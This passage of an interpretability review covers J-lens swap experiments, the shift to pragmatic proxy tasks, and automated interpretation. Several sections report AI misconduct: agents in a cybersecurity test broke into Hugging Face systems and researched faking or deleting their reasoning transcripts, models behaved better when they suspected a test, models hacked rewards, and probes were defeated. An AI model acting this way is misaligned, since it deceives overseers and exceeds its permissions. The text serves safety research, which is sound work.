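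The lens chooses directions by their effect on the output, which may remind readers of the subspace illusion, but it averages over unrelated prompts, so the directions were not fitted to these questions. Gurnee and colleagues also computed a vector for each intermediate concept independently, from average activations on prompts that implied it, and split the vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The table shows how often swaps along each part produced the intended answer on 90 questions.

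| Direction of the swap | Intended answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 60% |
| J-space part of the independent vector | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part made up only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variation, yet it had most of the effect.

Another test is closer to the Othello edits because it checks several consequences of one change. In one example, replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as intended. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the intended answer was the model's top answer in 76 trials, or in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. The edits worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Most failures involved concepts that the lens had barely detected before the edit, so the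 model may represent them in a form that single-token directions miss.

The experiments also show that the same information can be decodable during two tasks but affect the output in only one. When the model was given a Spanish passage, the lens detected "Spanish" whether the model had to name the language or continue the text. Swapping the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French" changed the language the model named, and made it name a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A claim that a model "uses" a variable should therefore specify the task as well as the layer.

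### Outside assessments

Anthropic invited several outside researchers to comment. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) found the swaps convincing evidence that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results. He considers the J-lens only a rough way to read that memory, and expects it to miss concepts and sometimes show ones that aren't there. He also notes that the lens finds variables but not the algorithm that computes them. He and two collaborators reproduced several of the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. On some prompts, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, which weakens the evidence for a separate intermediate step in those cases.

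*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compares the J-lens with the logit lens on two small models. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of one and at 22 of 23 layers of the other. This is evidence against the claim that the J-lens improves on the logit lens for every model. It is weaker evidence against the swap results, because Gurnee and colleagues performed the swaps on much larger models and leave open how the J-space depends on model size.

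Much of the public argument has been about consciousness, because Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information consciously available in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, see several close similarities between the two. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* calls the J-space an unfalsifiable way to track consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences, and the swaps would be the same evidence about world models whether or not the J-space tracks consciousness.

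A more relevant limitation is that the J-lens ranks single words without showing how they are connected. It might show "Alice", "Bob", "tall" and "short" without showing who is tall. A board state consists entirely of such pairings, between squares and their contents. The work on stories suggests that language models represent these pairings partly through pointers and positions. The J-lens has therefore not yet shown how individual concepts fit together into a state.

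### Which steps researchers have repeated

Researchers have clearly repeated the first step of the Othello argument in large models, where linear probes can read many facts about the situation a text describes. They have also repeated the second step for individual variables. In both the stories about drinks and the swap from "spider" to "ant", the models gave specific answers that the researchers had predicted. But these tests usually check one answer at a time, while the Othello edits had to produce the whole list of legal moves. The swaps also failed in at least 30% of cases, even on questions chosen to suit them.

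The evidence about mechanisms has more gaps. Lookbacks and attribution graphs explain parts of particular computations, but nobody has traced how a large model builds and uses a complete description of a situation. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that in some tasks models don't build a complete description.

Coherence has had the least attention. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction metrics to the language models of the time, using seating puzzles. The models could often solve the puzzles but did much worse on the metrics. Newer models may do better. The box stories would be a good test, since a short program can generate many different sets of instructions that leave the boxes with the same contents. Repeating the Othello edits on the box stories would be harder. If the model keeps no running record of the boxes, a researcher would have to change the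 separate pieces of information it looks up from the text, then check that its answers about every box still agree.

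## Should the field seek complete explanations or useful partial ones?

The field began with the hope of reverse-engineering whole networks. In a 2021 passage that testingthewaters quotes, Elhage and colleagues hoped this would help explain known safety problems, uncover new ones and perhaps anticipate problems in future models.

Researchers hoped above all that full reverse engineering would let them verify a model's aims. A model might behave well because it shares its developers' aims, or only because it expects to be tested, and a behavioural test may give the same result in both cases. Barez and colleagues say that standard safety methods, such as training on human feedback and deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, are not robust against the second possibility, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Someone who could read the whole computation could check the model's aims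 directly. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, points out that nobody can tell which models, if any, deserve authority over things like military equipment. But he reports that Nanda now thinks the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead.

Investigators still have to rely heavily on what models write. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the inquiry by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. The agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete those transcripts, and METR found small successful fakes in about 7% of those it evaluated. The published reports don't mention anyone reading the model's activations,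 and the investigators could not run the main model afterwards.

### The turn to practical work

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed at complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that progress towards that goal, including their own, had disappointed them. Features overlap within and across layers, dictionaries of features leave reconstruction errors that show no sign of disappearing, and self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Current models also work as agents that write long chains of reasoning, use tools and read the results, so explaining one action may mean explaining thousands of forward passes.

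The team now starts from a goal that would make advanced AI safer, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then picks a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards the goal, and tries the simplest methods on it first. Success on a good proxy task would change the researchers' minds about how much progress they have made.

The team wishes it had worked this way on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of its time in 2024. It measured how well they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error mattered. The team learned more from concrete tasks, such as the comparison with linear probes on harmful requests.

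A proxy task can also test understanding. In one experiment that Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend as an example to follow, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it.

Anthropic's team has moved in a similar direction. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that the team used to focus on a long-term programme to fully understand networks. It now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team wants to detect misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words, and to trace the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

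Lindsey stresses the demand for interpretability, while the DeepMind team stressed disappointing results. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating such cases often depends on knowing what the model was computing when it acted, which its output may not reveal.

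The obvious weakness of this approach is that a method can do well on the proxy task without achieving the real goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that only catches explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception. They advise researchers to keep looking for flaws in their own results, but *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of their proposal, objects that they don't say how anyone would notice that a proxy had stopped tracking its goal. That objection seems right, and it's hard to see how anyone could notice without some understanding of why the method worked.

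### What internal evidence has added

The DeepMind team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, the model never took the misaligned action, but in more than 80% of them it said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that might carry this suspicion. Some were as simple as the difference between the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Henry summarises what happened when they steered the model away from these directions:

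| Condition | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| No steering | 0% |
| Most steering settings | 0–5% |
| Worst settings | 8–9% |
| Previous model, for comparison | about 11% |

Steering also made the model mention tests less often. Random directions had neither effect.

A model with a true lapse rate of 8% would have no lapses in 100 independent scenarios only about once in 4,000 attempts, so luck is a poor explanation for the original zero if the worst settings are representative. They may not be, since they gave the highest rates of several settings. Steering can also damage a model in ways unrelated to suspicion, and random directions are a fairly weak control for that.

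It is less clear why the model's behaviour changed. Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that the model recognised the tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. Both accounts predict more misconduct when the model doesn't suspect a test, so the experiment can't show which is right. It does show that the perfect score was an unreliable guide to how the model would act in a situation it believed was real, which is worth knowing before a release even if the cause is unsettled.

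Steering required someone to guess what to look for. A newer method produces descriptions of activations in plain English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. They train one to turn an activation vector $h$ into a text, and the other to turn the text back into a vector:

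$$h \;\longrightarrow\; \text{description} \;\longrightarrow\; \hat h.$$

Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$, which they can do well only if the description carries information about the activation. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model apparently took a situation to be a test without saying so.

However, nothing in the training explicitly rewards true or readable descriptions. If the second copy learned to ignore a sentence, that sentence could be false without being penalized. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given statement, and that the describing model may invent the thoughts a monitor is looking for. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods, such as changing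 the prompt. Used this way, the descriptions are leads to investigate, which can be useful even if they are often wrong.

Shone and Dunlap found more direct internal evidence against a reassuring test result. They compared the neurons of ordinary models with those of versions trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who saw only the models' lower scores on test questions would have concluded that the models had forgotten it.

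Internal evidence can also be used for continuous monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is exploiting flaws in its grading instead of doing the task. Such probes don't depend on the model's honesty in its transcript, but they can be defeated. Henry cites work in which Bailey and colleagues reduced the share of cases that a probe caught to zero, though they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training. Nanda's answer to such problems is to use interpretability as one of several layers of defence, which helps as long as it doesn't miss the same cases as the other layers. Companies seem to do this in practice. One Anthropic risk report lists exploratory interpretability investigations alongside tests of sabotage ability and of whether written reasoning is faithful.

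### Finding a problem and ruling one out

These successes all consist of finding something. The original ambition was also to show that nothing was there, and partial tools are much worse at that. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and a tool that never raises a false alarm would detect such an aim half the time. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls only to

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9} \approx 5.3\%.$$

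With a detection rate of 95%, it would fall to about 0.6%. These numbers are invented. Nobody knows the detection rate for aims that arise by accident, because researchers can measure detection rates only on models in which they planted the aim themselves.

This is the best argument I can see for continuing with the ambitious programme, since no aim could go undetected if an explanation accounted for everything a model does. But it doesn't show that such an explanation is achievable. The DeepMind team doesn't rule one out either, and calls ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several. However, it thinks the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on another approach, and that the ambitious work should also have to show results on tasks.

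### The case for continued ambition

Cammarata thinks the bet has become much better. If most neurons are readable, the field can go back to studying networks directly, watching data flow through their circuits and testing explanations with large numbers of AI agents. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata's preliminary figure for a recent model is about 90%. The measures, models and tools all differ, so the size of the jump doesn't mean much, but the jump does suggest that some of the earlier pessimism was due to poor tools.

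The main objection to readable neurons was that there are too many for a person to follow, but a large team of AI agents might manage it. tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* (2026), also argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones, because different networks come to represent the world in similar ways. If that holds, developers could have a powerful model examined without needing to trust it.

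*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes a more specialised system. The research organisation Transluce plans to train a model on a large collection of experiments on another model, then on oversight tasks whose answers can be verified. People could ask it, for example, whether the other model has a hidden objective. The system would have to turn the question into something testable and produce the data to answer it. This is still a plan, and verified answers to questions about hidden objectives are among the hardest to get.

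Another argument for ambition comes from the history of science. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post doubts that scientists make important discoveries by working backwards from their likely impact. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used, let alone within ten years. Others in the discussion reply that most progress comes from small improvements. The DeepMind team leaves room for curiosity, but recommends limiting open-ended exploration to a set period (its own is two weeks) and then finding a task that tests the result. Two weeks is short, given that finding good variables can take years, as it did for modular multiplication.

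### How reliable is automated interpretation?

There is little direct evidence, but some of it is encouraging. In work by Tigges and colleagues, agents wrote descriptions of neurons that were good enough to predict much of the neurons' behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked agents to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read the plain-English descriptions did better than the baselines, and could succeed even without access to the data that had caused the misalignment.

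Cammarata also describes a failure in which an automated tool reported several unrelated functions for the neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. In many cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the tool missed because it considered only the preceding text. This error made the neuron look messier than it was, but an agent biased toward finding a single theme could just as easily make a neuron look tidier than it is.

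Scale makes such errors more serious. Suppose agents test 10,000 proposed explanations, of which 100 are true, with a test that accepts 80% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. They will accept 80 true explanations and 99 false ones. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare the field to brain imaging, where researchers once put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses to the people's emotions. They had run so many comparisons, without correcting for the number, that some came out positive by chance. Interpretability researchers have similarly obtained plausible explanations from random networks. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating explanations as statistical estimates, reporting their uncertainty and testing them against specific alternatives. Agents could do much of that work, since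 running the same analysis on a hundred random networks is tedious for people but easy to automate.

### Does understanding make models safer?

Barez and colleagues set out to answer this question, and they divide the field more finely than into ambitious and pragmatic camps. Their six research orientations are:

- pragmatic work on proxy tasks
- ambitious work towards complete explanations
- developmental work on how models learn
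- work across time, which looks for the causes of a model's behaviour
- introspective work, in which models interpret themselves
- automated work, which uses AI to scale up discovery

A single project can belong to several of these categories. For instance, Cammarata's programme is both ambitious and automated, and Lindsey's interest in root causes overlaps with the work across time.

They want researchers of every orientation to judge claims by a common standard. Their framework combines five dimensions in one protocol, so that a good score on one measure can't substitute for the rest. The faithful but incomplete circuits described earlier show why researchers need more than one measure.

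They say mechanistic work can support editing, steering and monitoring, but that it isn't clear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the critical failures that behavioural methods handle badly. They treat it as one methodology among many, and warn that a partial or mistaken explanation can create false confidence, that a method can fail once it is deployed, that attackers can exploit what researchers learn about a model, and that the work uses resources other safety research could have had. False confidence seems the most pressing of these risks, because an internal explanation sounds more authoritative than a test score even when the evidence for it is weaker.

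### What small models are for

The ambitious programme's search for complete explanations should succeed first in small models with a known ground truth, but the record there is discouraging. The network that adds modulo 113 is probably the most thoroughly explained of all, yet later researchers still disputed how it combines its two inputs.

Supporters of the pragmatic programme have less use for games because they want evidence from modern models. But Nanda, Engels and colleagues cite Othello-GPT's linear representation of the board as an example of what interpretability can discover. They also rely on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a hidden goal or some other troubling behaviour. As with the board in Othello, researchers know the right answer and can check their findings against it.

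Research on automated interpretation probably has the greatest need for small models, because the explanations that AI agents produce have to be checked, and an agent may recall a published circuit instead of analyzing the network. A short program can generate a new game whose rules appear in no paper, train a network on it and compare the agent's explanation with the game's true state.

The standard objection is that results from toy models don't transfer. According to Nanda, Engels and colleagues, most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter now, which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. Some findings have failed to carry over, including Othello-GPT's running record of the board, as the box stories showed. A bad result in a game can also understate how well a method works elsewhere, as may have happened with sparse autoencoders.

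Lessons from small models about how methods fail are more likely to apply to large ones. In a network of any size, a patch can activate a dormant pathway, and a strong probe can compute what it was supposed to detect. A small model can therefore show that a method can mislead, but not that it will work on a large model. Model organisms are closer to the real problem, but results from them may not generalize either. A goal that researchers deliberately trained into a model may be stored more simply, and so be easier to find, than one that emerged over months of ordinary training. Nobody yet has a confirmed example of a goal that emerged that way to use for comparison.
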